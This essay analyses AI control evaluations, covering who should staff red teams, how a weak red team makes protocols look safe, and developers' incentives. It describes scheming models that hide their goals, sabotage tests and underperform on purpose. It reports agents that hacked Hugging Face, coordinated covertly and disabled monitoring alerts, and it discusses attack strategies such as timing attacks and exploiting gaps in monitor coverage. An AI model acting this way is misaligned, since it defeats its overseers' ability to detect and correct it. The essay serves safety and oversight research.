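# Who should play the red team in AI control evaluations, and the incentive to make it weak

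## What the red team does in a control evaluation

Most tests that AI developers run for dangerous abilities measure what a model can do without safeguards in its way. A control evaluation instead measures whether the developer's safeguards would prevent serious harm if the model were secretly working against them. Developers can't get a treacherous model on demand, so a group of people called the red team plays its part. The resulting safety claim is only reliable if the red team's attacks are good.

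Ryan Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris argued for such tests in 2024, in *The case for ensuring that powerful AIs are controlled*, published by the AI safety research group Redwood Research. A firm that takes security seriously cannot be sure that every employee is loyal, so it limits the damage a few disloyal ones can do. Greenblatt and Shlegeris wanted AI companies to treat their models the same way. Alignment research tries to produce models that have no hostile aims, while control research asks what a hostile model could get away with if that fails.

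### Why people stand in for the model

These researchers worry about scheming, in which an AI model covertly and strategically pursues goals its developer did not intend. Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024) spelled out the definition in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*. The model's goals can differ from the intended ones in almost any way that gives it a reason to hide them. It behaves well under observation and pursues its own goals when it judges that discovery is unlikely or that the gain is worth the risk. It also plans over many steps, unlike a faulty model that reacts badly to some input. Earlier writers had mostly used the word for behaviour during training, but Balesni and colleagues included scheming that begins later, while the model is in use. A later proposal from Redwood Research would extend control evaluations to models that turn hostile only occasionally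 or because someone tampered with their training data.

A control protocol is the set of safeguards (monitoring, restrictions, human review) meant to prevent serious harm even if the model is scheming. Telling a scheming model to attack the protocol would not test it properly, because the model does best by making a weak attack, letting the developer guard against that one, and saving a stronger one for later. Redwood Research expected scheming models to sabotage the experiments that developers run to check whether a deployment is safe. Watching for good behaviour does not help much either, since a scheming model would behave well for as long as it thought it was being watched.

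So the red team has to supply what the model would hold back. It searches for a plan that could get past the protocol, then makes the model carry it out, either by instructing it or by training it further on the steps. The resulting behaviour, called the attack policy, replaces the model's own behaviour and represents what a scheming model would do. The trials run in a safe setting with a harmless substitute for the real disaster, such as the theft of dummy data. The attack success rate is the share of trials in which the attack policy causes the forbidden outcome without being stopped.

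The developer wins if it catches the model attempting sabotage. Greenblatt and Shlegeris defended this rule by arguing that once a company has caught its model, it knows it has a serious problem and is far more likely to shut the model down. A protocol therefore only has to prevent successful sabotage until the model is first caught.

None of this requires evidence that the model is scheming. Redwood proposed treating a model as suspect as soon as it is capable enough that nobody can rule out scheming.

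### The red team, the blue team and the judge

Balesni and colleagues, from Apollo Research, the UK's AI Safety Institute, Redwood and elsewhere, described the test as a contest between a blue team and a red team, overseen by a judge. The blue team designs the control protocol and argues that it would prevent unacceptable outcomes even if the model tried to subvert it. The red team argues the opposite and must propose at least one way the model could cause such an outcome. The judge keeps the contest fair and decides whether the evidence is sufficient. The contest follows a repeating cycle of four steps.

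1. The red team lists safety properties that it expects the model could violate despite the protocol. For the most important of these it proposes an attack and a set of tests that would reveal a violation.
2. The blue team may object that the proposal is unfair. The judge then rules on whether the violation would be serious enough to sink the overall safety argument, whether the proposed tests would detect it, and whether the attack is a fair one. If the answer to any of these is no, the red team has to come back with something else.
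3. The red team runs the tests, and the judge weighs the results.
4. If the results persuade the judge that the protocol is sufficient, the red team moves on to its next proposal. If they do not, the blue team must change the protocol, and a new round begins.

The contest ends when the red team has no more proposals that the judge accepts. The developer may then deploy the model with the latest version of the protocol. The red team can still make new proposals afterwards, and the judge can pause or restrict the deployment if one is serious enough.

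Balesni and colleagues offered this as an outline and noted that nobody had tested it extensively in practice. In *AI Control Safety Cases*, a talk from March 2025, Korbak described a five-step version from the UK institute, by then renamed the AI Security Institute, that divides the work differently. The blue team builds the safeguards. The red team works out attacks, asks the developer for tasks that give those attacks a good opening, and builds the substitute models. Everyone then runs a trial deployment, and the developer extrapolates from it to the full scale of real use. This version has no judge, and the developer both makes the tasks and produces the final estimate.

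Under the stopping rule, deployment goes ahead once the red team stops making proposals, whatever the reason. The team may have tried everything without breaking the protocol, but it may also have run out of time or ideas, or stopped because the judge kept turning its proposals down.

### The probability that the result estimates

The results go into a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is unlikely to cause serious harm in a given use. Safety cases are standard in many industries where failure kills people, and a company can keep one for internal use or give it to a regulator. Redwood Research's *Thoughts on the conservative assumptions in AI control* says it is not very likely that AI developers will write safety cases in a form outsiders can follow. But any public assurance that cites a control evaluation relies on the same reasoning, whatever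 its format.

Balesni and colleagues broke the risk down into a product of three probabilities:

P(scheming leads to an unacceptable outcome) = P(the model can scheme) × P(it will scheme, given that it can) × P(an unacceptable outcome, given that it will scheme)

The red team's result is evidence only about the chance of harm if the model is scheming. It isn't meant to show whether the model is scheming, and it doesn't.

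In practice, the estimate depends heavily on the chance of harm given scheming. A developer could try to show that its model lacks the reasoning that scheming requires, but Balesni and colleagues judged in 2024 that frontier models were already close to acquiring it. They also saw so little agreement on how to argue that a capable model will not choose to scheme that they would accept such arguments only as supporting evidence. A developer that can make neither argument has to set both probabilities to one, so the product equals the chance of harm given scheming. If the model is too weak to do damage, tests without any safeguards can show that this chance is low. For a stronger model, the developer has to rely on the protocol and needs a red team to test it.

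Balesni and colleagues worked through a hypothetical example with invented numbers. An AI agent inside a company succeeds in about half of its simulated attacks without safeguards and in about 0.75% with the final protocol, a rate the judge accepts. In the safety case they wrote for this example, the 0.75% figure depends on several further claims, including that the red team's attack policies are as capable as a real misaligned model and that the evaluation missed no significantly better strategy. The trials don't establish either claim, so readers of the safety case need other grounds for believing them.

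The same dependence appears in Korbak's illustrative safety case for the claim that the chance of a certain kind of data theft is at most 1%. The measured attack success rate is an upper bound on the real risk only if the developer deploys the same safeguards it tested, the developer extrapolates cautiously from the trial to real use, and the red team is as effective as a real scheming model would be. Without the last condition, the 1% describes only the red team's performance.

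### Why a weak red team produces a good score

A protocol gets its score from the best attack that the red team found. The real danger depends on the best attack that a scheming model could find:

measured risk = highest success rate among the attacks the red team tried

real risk = highest success rate among the attacks a scheming model could devise

Suppose the best attack a model could carry out against protocol A works 1% of the time. Protocol B has a weakness that a model could exploit 30% of the time, but the red team misses it, and the best attack it finds works 1% of the time. Both protocols score 1%, but only protocol A is sound. Protocol B scored as well because its red team was underpowered, meaning it had too little skill, time, access or freedom to find attacks as good as a scheming model's.

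A weak red team mostly makes a protocol look safer than it is. If the team breaks the protocol, that result holds regardless of the team's skill, provided the judge was right that a real model could have done the same. But if the team fails, the result is hard to interpret until someone establishes how good the team was. Running more trials of a mediocre attack doesn't solve this, because it only gives a more precise estimate of how often that attack succeeds.

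Greenblatt and Shlegeris, two of the main advocates of control evaluations, guessed that if an evaluation put the chance of catastrophe from scheming models at under 1%, the actual chance would more likely be 5% to 20%. The higher figure accounts for every way the evaluation itself can fail, not only a weak red team.

An ordinary exam has a milder form of the problem. A lazy examiner can set easy questions, so that weak students get high marks, but anyone who knows the subject can read the questions afterwards and see that they were easy. The record of a control evaluation contains only the attacks that the red team tried. A critic may find them unimpressive, but can settle the matter only by finding a better attack that nobody tried, which means doing the red team's job again with the same access to the protocol.

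The critic often won't have that access. Balesni and colleagues recommended that developers keep the details of their safeguards secret so that models cannot learn about them and adapt. This advice is sensible, but it means that outsiders may see the score without seeing the attacks behind it.

Control evaluations also depend on judgement. Redwood Research's *Takeaways from sketching a control safety case* describes how its author used to think of an evaluation as a procedure that takes in a red team, a protocol and some computing power and returns a reliable bound on risk, but dropped this view after working through the details. Someone has to decide which tasks to test on, how far the red team may modify the model, whether the harmless substitute resembles the real disaster, and how to turn the raw success rate into an estimate of risk. The tasks may even be useless if a real model would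 carry out its plan over a longer period than any test can simulate. The author did not think experiments could settle all of these questions and expected safety cases to contain a fair amount of judgement, so readers of the final estimate have good reason to ask who made those judgements.

### Who fills the roles

Balesni and colleagues said little about who should play the red team. They seem to have pictured the blue team as the developer's own staff, since they suggested giving its members stock in the organisation. They required the red team to have a clear incentive to uncover weaknesses, because every flaw it finds can delay a release that the developer wants. One of several ways they listed to create that incentive was to include outside parties, such as government AI safety institutes or specialised expert organisations. They called incentives an open problem.

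They assigned nobody to the judge's role, and their discussion of incentives covers only the two teams. This is an odd gap, because the judge decides which attacks are fair, which violations matter, when the evidence is good enough, and whether to halt a model already in use. A strong red team achieves no more than a weak one if the judge rejects its best proposals as unfair. If the judge works for the developer, making the red team independent helps less than it appears to.

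Greenblatt and Shlegeris suggested in their essay that AI companies could commit to high-quality control evaluations "(or perhaps have an outside evaluator do them)" and to reaching a sufficient level of safety by that measure. They thought such a commitment was workable because people would find it easier to agree on standards of evidence for control than for other approaches to safety. They did not say who the outside evaluator should be or who should pay for it. They did say that the work takes competent, well-resourced people and strong support from the company whose model is being tested, so an outside evaluator would need the support of the company it was trying to prove wrong.

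## Deciding how strong the red team must be

A red team's failure to break a protocol is reassuring only if a scheming model would have failed too. Greenblatt and Shlegeris of Redwood Research therefore required a red team at least as good at finding attacks as the scheming models it represents. Balesni and colleagues required a team that is better than the models at subverting the safeguards. They knew of no reliable way to show that a team meets this standard, and they were unsure whether any team could meet it once models become capable enough.

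Both groups thought the standard was plausible for the models they expected soon, because people have advantages that a model working in secret lacks. A red team can think for weeks, discuss its plans openly, read the company's security documents and get help from weaker AI models that nobody suspects of scheming. It can also adjust a failed attack and try again, while a model that fails will probably get caught.

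These advantages depend on how the developer runs its models. Greenblatt and Shlegeris noted that the advantage in thinking time disappears if models can secretly build up shared knowledge about how to attack, and they wanted developers to prevent this by restricting what copies of a model can remember and pass to each other. Developers can't take such restrictions for granted. In July 2026 a group of OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and coordinated the attack over several days on an unsanctioned message board, according to an investigation by METR, a nonprofit that assesses risks from AI models (excerpted in beSpacific, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026).

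The required strength also rises with each generation of models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* concluded that agents in internal use at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", meaning groups of agents that run without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made them highly robust. METR expected that robustness to increase substantially in the following months, so a red team that was strong enough in March may be too weak by autumn.

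### What makes a red team strong

A developer can weaken a red team by cutting any of nine things, and each cut tends to lower the measured risk without making the protocol safer.

| What the developer cuts | Why the measured risk falls |
|---|---|
| Skill | The team thinks of weaker attacks and may never think of the best kind. |
| Time | The team tries fewer ideas and drops promising ones before they work. |
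| Staff | Fewer people bring fewer kinds of expertise, so whole classes of attack go untried. |
| Computing power | The team can't afford enough training runs to make a good plan work. |
| Knowledge of the protocol | The team wastes effort guessing how the safeguards work. |
| Permission to retrain the model | The model may carry out a good plan badly, perhaps on purpose. |
| Repeated attempts | The team can't learn from its failures. |
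| Scope | Weaknesses in the excluded systems never enter the score. |
| Definition of success | The judge records a damaging attack as a failure. |

Real red teams have had few people and little time. METR (2026) had one employee, David Rein, spend three weeks attacking a subset of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems, with substantial access to internal information and to staff who could answer his questions. He found several new vulnerabilities, but none severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's risk report. In a similar exercise at OpenAI that summer, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher for three weeks, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. Since one person found several new vulnerabilities in three weeks, a longer search would probably find more.

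*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) offers a useful rule for the red team's knowledge and access, although it deals with human novices who misuse a model. The red team should have at least as much access and information as the attackers it represents. It may retry as often as it likes within a reasonable rate limit, choose the easiest targets first, and use any tricks that real attackers could find on the web. A scheming model works inside the company and may have read much of the company's code, so by the same rule the red team that represents it needs an insider's knowledge. Greenblatt and Shlegeris suggested assuming that the model knows as much as an employee of the developer.

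Letting the red team retrain the model matters because a scheming model has a reason to perform badly in the test. Redwood Research's later essay on conservative assumptions recommends training the model on demonstrations and on tasks where the testers can verify good performance, so that it can't easily hide its abilities. A red team that is only allowed to prompt the model can't tell whether an attack failed because the protocol worked or because the model didn't try.

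A red team that tests only the monitor can underestimate the risk, because the monitor may not cover all of the traffic. CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* reported METR's estimate that OpenAI's monitoring system could cover only about 75% to 94% of the traffic from internal agents that ran on GPT-5.5 or a stronger model. Suppose a monitor stops 99% of attacks in the traffic it covers, but covers only 90% of the traffic, and no other safeguard exists. A red team that tests only the monitor will measure a risk of 1%, but a model that attacks at random will succeed about 11% of the time, and one that knows where the gap is will succeed far more often.

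The definition of success can also weaken the red team. If the forbidden outcome is the theft of a complete file, an attack that copies nine tenths of it counts as a failure. If any alarm counts as catching the model, the protocol succeeds even when nobody reads the alarm until after the theft. Both rules can look reasonable, but even a red team with unlimited time and skill can't overcome them.

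### Why a short search lets a weak protocol pass

An invented example shows how much the length of the search matters. Suppose each attack idea has a true success rate drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 40%, and the red team measures every rate perfectly. The protocol fails if the team finds any idea that succeeds more than 25% of the time.

The chance that a single idea stays within the limit is 25/40, or 0.625. The protocol passes only if every idea stays within it, so for a team that tries k ideas:

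P(the protocol passes) = 0.625^k

If the red team has one idea, the protocol passes 62.5% of the time. With three ideas it passes about 24% of the time, and with nine about 1.5%. The reported risk also rises with the number of ideas, because the score comes from the best attack found. On average, the best attack works 20% of the time for a team with one idea, 30% for a team with three and 36% for a team with nine.

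A team with more time will have more ideas, but its skill and permissions limit how good those ideas can be. A less skilled team, or one that isn't allowed to retrain the model, might never produce the attacks at the top of the range. The chance of passing then changes as follows.

| Success rates of the ideas the team can produce | 1 idea | 3 ideas | 9 ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 40% | 62.5% | 24% | 1.5% |
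| 0 to 30% | 83% | 58% | 19% |
| 0 to 25% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The team in the bottom row could work for years and the protocol would still pass, because extra time can't replace skills or permissions the team doesn't have. A red team also needs varied ideas, since nine versions of the same trick are worth little more than one. This is a reason to recruit people with different backgrounds.

### How far to trust a low number

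The example covers only search error, the gap between the best attack the team tried and the best one available. Real teams also face sampling error, because they estimate each attack's success rate from a limited number of trials. Standard statistical methods handle sampling error well. If an attack works with probability p, the chance that it fails n times in a row is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives approximately 3/n, which is the 95% upper bound on the success rate after n trials without a success. The bound is therefore about 1% after 300 failed trials and about 0.1% after 3,000.

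That bound applies only to the attack tested, on tasks like those in the trials. A developer can truthfully report thousands of trials and a very low upper bound after testing a single poor idea for an attack, so anyone judging the claim needs to know how many distinct ideas the red team tried as well as how many trials it ran.

With a fixed number of trials, a team has to trade one error against the other. It could run 300 trials of one attack, or ten trials each of thirty attacks. Ten trials measure each attack badly, since one that fails all ten could still have a success rate of about 26%. But they are a good way to find dangerous attacks, because one that works 30% of the time has about a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in ten trials. A sensible team would therefore start with a few trials of many attacks and then run many new trials of the best candidates, since the highest score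 out of thirty was probably due partly to luck.

Greenblatt and Shlegeris guessed that a measured risk below 1% probably means an actual risk of 5% to 20%. They did not expect evaluators to fully solve the problems of finding good enough attacks and of measuring a model's abilities while the model may be sabotaging the measurement. The errors from these two problems worried them most, and running more trials does not remove those errors. They chose the range by judgement rather than deriving it from data.

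To see what the range implies, suppose the evaluation is either sound, in which case the risk is 1%, or has missed something important, in which case the risk is 50%. An overall risk of 5% then means about an 8% chance that the evaluation missed something, and an overall risk of 20% means about a 39% chance. If the developer runs more trials and lowers the risk for a sound evaluation from 1% to 0.1%, an overall risk of 5% only drops to about 4.2%. Halving the chance of a miss instead would lower it to about 3%. Once the measured risk is low, money spent on a better search lowers the overall risk more than money spent on more trials.

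The 5% to 20% is the risk if the model is scheming, so the overall risk may be much lower. If there were a 10% chance of scheming, it would be 0.5% to 2%. But the 5% to 20% estimate is for careful evaluations by competent, well-resourced people. A result from a weaker team deserves a larger correction, and nobody has worked out how much larger.

### When a red team is too strong

Although the argument so far favours stronger red teams, they often get advantages that a real model would lack. In much of its own work, Redwood Research assumes that the model attacks consistently, knows exactly which safeguards are in place, coordinates perfectly with its other copies, and can attack at a precisely chosen rate, such as once in 10,000 opportunities. In one study, the researchers needed a complicated numerical optimisation on graphics processors to find the best attack rate. The essay's author thought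 it basically absurd to suppose that a model could work this out in its head.

Retraining can also make the test overstate the danger. If the red team trains the model on too narrow a set of attacks, it may teach the model skills that it would not otherwise have had. Greenblatt and Shlegeris raised a similar concern that a red team with plenty of time may write better plans than any model could think of unaided. They suggested limiting each plan to roughly 4,000 words and leaving the model to work out the rest.

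In the invented example, suppose the model would think of only one of the team's nine ideas and couldn't test it in advance. The protocol would be good enough against that model 62.5% of the time, but the nine-idea team would approve it only 1.5% of the time. So 61% of the time, the developer would reject a protocol that was good enough for the model it actually had.

If an evaluation wrongly rejects a protocol, the developer may have to add expensive human review, give the model less useful work or stop using it. Greenblatt and Shlegeris wanted control partly so that developers could use powerful models for safety research, and they thought very conservative evaluations would be too hard for such models to pass. Redwood's later essay adds that these tests undervalue some cheap safeguards. For example, having one copy of a model check another's work probably works well if the copies can't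 or don't collude, but a test that assumes perfect collusion will rate it poorly.

The same essay still defends giving the red team these advantages, because a model might have them. It could learn about the safeguards from news reports, published papers or the training that prepares it for work at the company. Planning may not take long either. The author thought a very intelligent person who knows game theory could often find a nearly optimal strategy in under an hour. Computer security has a similar tradition of designing systems as if the enemy knows how they work.

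The essay also warns about letting developers argue from a model's weaknesses. Testers can measure how well a model carries out a given plan, but it is much harder to show that the model could never have thought of the plan. A developer could exploit this uncertainty to build a misleading safety argument. It could also mislead itself by running several weak experiments and relying on the ones that happened to look reassuring.

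The case for generous assumptions about the red team's strength is strongest where a failure would be catastrophic, because wasted work is easier to recover from than a catastrophe. But if no useful protocol can meet a standard, developers may ignore it, and then it protects nobody. The essay's author reported that AI companies considered his conservative standards too costly. He thought that about half of control research should use them.

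### Telling a good reason from an excuse

A developer can therefore have good reasons to limit its red team. The best limits copy a weakness that the model actually has. In Redwood's control evaluations, the red team prepares an attack by studying the kinds of tasks the model will face, practising against the monitor and calculating how often to strike. It isn't allowed to see the particular tasks in the final trial, so the model has to adapt the attack to them by itself. This limits what the model can do during the attack, but people can still search freely for the best attack beforehand.

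Limits on the red team's search itself are much harder to justify this way. A three-week deadline, a small staff and a rule against attacking certain systems don't correspond to any weakness in a model. A developer that calls such a limit realistic should be able to name the weakness it represents.

A restriction on the red team also needs evidence about the model. Suppose the developer hides the monitor's code from the red team because the model wouldn't know it. This is a good reason if the model has no access to the code and careful tests, including ones that train it to reveal what it knows, suggest that it can't guess the details, but it is an excuse if nobody checked. In Balesni and colleagues' hypothetical safety case, the AI agent could read the company's code repositories and internal messages, so hiding the monitor's code from the red team would have been hard to defend.

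Some of a model's weaknesses exist only because of how the developer uses it. For instance, a red team may have to attack without memory of earlier sessions because the model has none. The developer then has to enforce that restriction in real use for as long as it relies on the evaluation's result, and test again if it later gives the model memory or a way to message its other copies.

A developer that sets limits on the red team before the test and writes down its reasons can't easily choose the limits to suit the result. If it calls an attack unrealistic only after the attack has worked, the judge should ask whether it would have raised the same objection if the attack had failed.

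If it is unclear whether a limit on the red team is realistic, the developer can run the test with and without the limit and publish both results. If the measured risk is 2% with the limit and 3% without it, the dispute hardly matters. If it is 2% with the limit and 30% without it, the safety claim depends almost entirely on the model being as weak as the limit assumes, and readers know to examine the evidence for that assumption.

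Finally, some limits on the red team exist for reasons other than realism. An attack may be too dangerous to rehearse, a system may contain trade secrets, or the money may run out. These reasons can be honest, but the limits still leave part of the protocol untested. If trade secrets keep the red team out of one system, the developer can report the risk it measured in the other systems but has no measurement for that one.

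## Who gains from a weak red team

A developer usually decides how much time, staff and access its red team gets, so the strength of the test depends partly on the developer's incentives. A developer that would lose a lot by using an unsafe protocol has a reason to fund a strong red team, but if it would lose more from a delayed release, it has a reason to prefer a weak one.

### The developer's calculation

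Four quantities describe the choice:

- q is the chance that the protocol is unsafe.
- s is the chance that the test reveals this if it is true.
- C is what the developer loses when its protocol fails the test, mostly through delay and rework.
- L is what the developer itself loses, on average, if it uses an unsafe protocol.

Assume for now that a safe protocol always passes. If the protocol is unsafe, the developer loses C when the test reveals the problem and L when the test misses it:

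expected loss = q × [s × C + (1 − s) × L] + cost of the test

A stronger red team raises s, which makes C more likely and L less likely. The developer comes out ahead only if

q × (gain in s) × (L − C) > extra cost of testing

Suppose the protocol has a 20% chance of being unsafe. A weak red team would detect an unsafe protocol 30% of the time, and a strong one 80% of the time. Failing the test costs the developer $500 million, and the strong team costs $5 million more than the weak one. The strong team then has a 10% chance (0.2 × 0.5) of catching an unsafe protocol that the weak team would have passed. Whether the developer benefits from this depends on L, its loss from deploying an unsafe protocol.

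| Whose loss | Average loss from an unsafe protocol | Value of the extra detection | Net gain from the strong team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | $300 million | −$20 million | −$25 million |
| Developer | $550 million | $5 million | $0 |
| Developer | $1 billion | $50 million | $45 million |
| Society as a whole | $5 billion | $450 million | $445 million |

The developer in the first row would be $20 million worse off with the strong team even if that team worked for free, because finding the flaw costs the developer $500 million, while leaving it in place costs $300 million on average. The developer will want the strong team only if L rises or C falls.

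Testing earlier can lower C. A failed test is most expensive just before a launch, when customers are waiting and the developer has little time to redesign. If the same developer ran the test months earlier and failing cost only $100 million, it would gain $15 million from the strong team.

L is an average, so it can be modest even when the possible disaster is enormous. Suppose an unsafe protocol has a 5% chance of causing a disaster that costs the developer $6 billion and society $100 billion. The average loss is then $300 million for the developer and $5 billion for society. A company also can't lose more than it owns, so beyond some point a worse disaster increases society's loss but not L.

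Companies have less reason to invest in safety when harm is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to its source, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Sabotage by a scheming model could be all of these, because the model would try to hide it. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) analyses a company that supplies a language model to several competing firms. The supplier may spend too little on safety because it doesn't collect the full value of the spending, while competition generally leads the firms that buy the model to spend more than would maximise the industry's profit. The analysis supports the general point about suppliers, but it covers harms such as toxicity and misinformation and doesn't show how much a supplier would underspend on preventing scheming.

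### What raises the developer's own loss

Some of the harm from a control failure falls on the developer. A model that helps a stranger make abusive images mostly hurts other people, but a scheming model works inside the developer's own network, where it could destroy research or switch off monitoring. Developers therefore have more reason to test rigorously for control failures than for many kinds of misuse. This incentive is weaker when the model would use their computers to attack someone else.

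Reputation raises L only if the public learns of a failure and blames the developer. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI came under heavy pressure, and in November it named four outside evaluators that would get deep access to its systems. One of them, Apollo Research, will assess whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against their developers and whether the safeguards would detect it. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* says political pressure forced OpenAI into the agreement. That is a stronger claim than OpenAI made in its own statement, where it said the work also supported its commitments under a White House accord on AI.

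The announcement came in the same week as a lawsuit from California that shows how liability can raise L. Attorney General Rob Bonta filed it on 16 November 2026. He alleges that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). He argues that the Hugging Face attack was foreseeable because OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous. The suit concerns the conditions in which OpenAI ran its tests, not a control evaluation, but similar reasoning could still apply to a developer that relied on a red team it knew to be weak.

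OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appears to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. According to the Associated Press report *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), he said the company had published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards since the attack, and would keep working constructively with Bonta's office. No court has ruled on the allegations.

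Bonta wants penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. He also says OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted 80 violations by each of the two named defendants, the penalties would total $400,000, which is tiny compared with the $500 million cost of a delay. A court might count far more violations. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and change its practices, which could cost much more than the penalties.

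The suit relies partly on OpenAI's own disclosures, including the count of more than 80 incidents and a report Bonta cites that agents inside the company were able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. Another developer might conclude that a strong red team produces evidence for future plaintiffs. Liability would then raise the cost of finding a flaw as well as the cost of missing one, and the developer's choice would depend on the difference between the two. Bonta also accuses OpenAI of a lack of transparency, so withholding findings carries a legal risk too, but a developer that never looked for a flaw has no findings to withhold.

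Liability can also be set too high. Loseto, Henry and Ottaviani (2022), in *Regulation with Experimentation*, argued that liability usefully discourages excessive experimentation when an activity brings others little benefit, but can deter activities that benefit others greatly. If L exceeded the loss to society, a developer might abandon a model whose use was worth the risk.

### When the developer has to convince someone

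By this calculation, a developer whose L is below C would do best not to test. It may test anyway because its board, its customers or a regulator wants evidence. The result then has to persuade a judge, and it matters whether the judge knows how strong the red team was.

With the invented numbers, a protocol that passes the weak team's test has about a 15% chance of being unsafe, compared with about 5% for one that passes the strong team's test. A judge who accepts at most a 5% chance will insist on the strong team if they know which team did the work. If they mistake the weak team for the strong one, they will approve a protocol that is about three times as likely to be unsafe as they believe.

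Someone who designs the test that another person relies on can gain from how they design it. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gives the example of a prosecutor who wants as many convictions as possible. The judge convicts whenever guilt is at least as likely as innocence, and 30 of every 100 defendants are guilty. An investigation that always revealed the truth would lead to 30 convictions. The prosecutor can get 60 with an investigation that implicates all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones, because each implicated defendant is then exactly as likely to be guilty as innocent.

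The judge in this example knows exactly what the prosecutor is doing, and convicting is still reasonable on the evidence. But the evidence doesn't make the judge more accurate overall. The judge decides 70 cases out of 100 correctly, and would also have been right in 70 by acquitting everyone.

A developer that cares only about approval would choose a red team just strong enough to satisfy the judge. If the protocol has a 20% chance of being unsafe and the judge accepts a remaining risk of 5%, the developer's ideal team would find an unsafe protocol's problem about 79% of the time. If the judge accepts 15%, that rate falls to about 29%.

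This result assumes that the judge reasons correctly, sees how the test works and gets a truthful report of the outcome. The second assumption is doubtful because Balesni and colleagues knew of no reliable way to show that a red team is strong enough. A trusting judge would accept the weak team's results. A careful judge who couldn't tell how strong the team was would suspect that it was weak and might refuse approval, which would give the developer a reason to look for ways to prove its team's strength.

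Real judges may not be as careful as the theory requires. *Persuasion Bias in Science* reports an experiment in which researchers could choose their samples strategically to win approval. The researchers behaved as the theory predicts, but the evaluators deviated from it significantly.

Henry and Ottaviani (2019), in *Research and the Approval Process*, studied repeated testing, with drug approval as their main application. A company pays for research bit by bit, all results become public, and the company gains the same amount from approval whether the drug is good or harmful. In one arrangement, the company decides when to stop and makes a single take-it-or-leave-it request. It stops as soon as the evidence is good enough for the evaluator to approve. In another, the evaluator commits to a standard of evidence before the research starts. When research is free and delay costs nothing, the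 evaluator approves too many harmful drugs under the first arrangement and makes no errors under the second.

If research or delay is expensive enough, the ranking reverses, and it is better overall to let the company decide when to apply. The evaluator doesn't pay for the research, so it sets a demanding standard, and the company gives up too early on drugs that may be good. Letting the company decide reduces this loss.

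It isn't obvious which case fits a control evaluation, because a few more weeks of red teaming cost little compared with a launch, but delaying the launch may cost a lot. Henry and Ottaviani also measured welfare as the sum of the company's and the evaluator's payoffs, so their comparison covers a catastrophe only if the evaluator counts the losses of everyone it would hurt. Their basic model has no equivalent of L, although they note that losses from liability and damaged reputation would be easy to add. A developer may also keep its red team's results private, which the company in their model can't do.

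### How a red team becomes weak without bad faith

A developer can end up with a weak red team even when everyone involved wants a good test, simply because it is confident in its protocol. The q in the calculation is the developer's own estimate, and an evaluation is one of the main ways to check it. If L is $1 billion, a developer that puts q at 20% expects to gain $45 million from the strong team. A developer that puts q at 2% expects only to break even, and a busy manager there could honestly decide that the extra testing isn't worth the effort.

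Deadlines are another major reason red teams are weak. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to evaluate the Astra model before release but got four, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. Under a standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio cut the scope of its assessment. This wasn't a control evaluation, but a control red team has the same problem if it comes last before a fixed launch date, because every earlier delay leaves it less time.

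*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes internal pressure on company safety teams to narrow the scope of their work or sign off early. Each reduction in scope may look sensible by itself. A team might skip one system because another group is about to replace it, and a second because the only engineer who understands it is busy with the launch. The final report then covers the systems that were easiest to test, which may not be the ones a scheming model would attack.

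Fixing only the weaknesses that the red team found can make a protocol look better than it is. Suppose a protocol has ten equally serious weaknesses, the red team finds three, and the blue team repairs those three. If the red team repeats its attacks, they all fail and the protocol gets a perfect score, even though seven weaknesses remain. A new team that found three of the original ten at random would have a 1 in 120 chance of finding only the repaired three, so it would almost certainly break the protocol.

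That calculation assumes the new team tries different attacks. People who trained together, read the same papers and worked on the same company's systems tend to share ideas about which attacks are worth trying. A second team from the same office may look for the same three weaknesses and report that the repairs worked.

Stopping after the first pass weakens a test in a similar way. Suppose the strong red team has an independent 80% chance of finding the problem in an unsafe protocol each round. After each failure, the blue team makes a change that doesn't really solve the problem, and the teams repeat the test until the protocol passes or has failed five times. The protocol fails all five rounds only about 33% of the time (0.8^5), so the strong team is barely better than the weak one, which finds the problem 30% of the time in a single round. Each round is a fair test, but a reader who sees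 only the final pass will think the evidence is much stronger than it is.

### What the people doing the testing want

Employees who play the red team can have personal reasons to make it weak. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* gives red teamers the goal of making the measured risk as high as they can, and part of its argument is that they have good incentives to do so. Staff who own shares in the developer have a financial reason to keep the measured risk low, though it can be small. If the developer is worth $500 billion and a failed test costs it $500 million, an employee with $2 million in shares loses about $2,000. The disapproval of colleagues who have worked for months towards a launch may matter more.

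The developer can still influence evaluators from outside the company. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) points out that the developer controls the terms whether it only gives evaluators access or commissions and pays them. Paid evaluators usually want to be hired again. Suppose an evaluator earns $2 million from each review and hopes for five more from the same developer. If a harsh report lowers its chance of getting that work by 30 percentage points, the report costs it $3 million in expected earnings, which is more than it earns from the review.

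A good reputation with other clients could outweigh such a loss, but only if those clients can tell a thorough evaluator from a lenient one.

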